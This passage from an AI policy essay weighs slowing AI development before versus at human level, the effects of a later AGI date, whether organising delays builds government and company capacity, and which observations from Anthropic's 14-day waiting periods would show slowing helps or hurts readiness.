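Stopping AI development at human level would probably be harder than stopping it sooner. By then AI would be doing much of the research. If this made progress ten times as fast, officials who took a month to recognise that AI had reached human level would overshoot by what used to be ten months of progress. Another month of development would also be worth more to companies and armies, and better algorithms would let smaller clusters do dangerous work. But the danger would be harder to deny, and safety researchers would have more capable AI to help them. Even someone who wants most of the delay to come at human level therefore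 has good reason to build and test the means of stopping beforehand.

### What else a later date would change

AI progress can also slow without anyone deciding to slow it, for instance because of a chip shortage or a run of failed ideas. But a delay in AGI from 2028 to 2032 would change more than the time available to prepare.

By 2032 the United States will have a different president, who may be more or less willing to bargain with China. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 39 times its 2028 level, so developers could run far more copies of the new system from the first day. China would probably make more of its own chips. This would weaken American export controls as a bargaining tool, but China might be more willing to accept equal limits if it were closer to the United States in capability. Developers might also be using different methods, to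 which some of today's safety research would no longer apply. A later arrival would therefore give institutions more time, but might also make the transition more abrupt.

A deliberate delay differs because organising it can build capacity. To enforce a waiting period, a government needs evaluators inside the companies, a legal power to hold a model back and a procedure for releasing it. These would remain useful even if the first delay achieved nothing else. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement and wants laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved.

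It is easy to overestimate how much organising a slowdown builds capacity. Countries that manage to organise one will tend to be more capable already, so a simple comparison with other countries would make earlier strengths look like effects of the slowdown. The same few specialists may also have to run the slowdown and do the safety work it is meant to allow. Organising a slowdown builds capacity only if governments and companies train more people.

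### Observations that would favour each side

Several of these disputes depend on facts that researchers could record during even a modest slowdown.

| Question | Evidence that slowing raises readiness | Evidence that it erodes readiness |
|---|---|---|
| What did people finish in the time? | Trained evaluators, completed tests, rules in force | Missed deadlines and further postponements |
| Did safety tests affect decisions? | Developers fixed or withheld models that failed | Developers released every model on schedule, whatever the results |
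| What did rivals do? | They accepted similar limits | Less careful developers closed the gap |
| What happened when limits eased? | Capabilities rose in steps | Capabilities jumped |
| Who controlled the limits? | Several bodies that courts could overrule | One company or government |
| How did other dangers change? | Patching and DNA screening improved faster than attackers did | Attackers improved faster than the defences |

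Anthropic's waiting periods could provide some of this evidence soon. Before each one, the company could publish its planned safety work, and the embedded evaluators could later report how much was finished, what faults it revealed and whether Anthropic changed the model as a result. If important tests were regularly incomplete after 14 days, that would support a longer wait. If the staff finished in three days and had nothing useful left to do, more time at that stage would add little.
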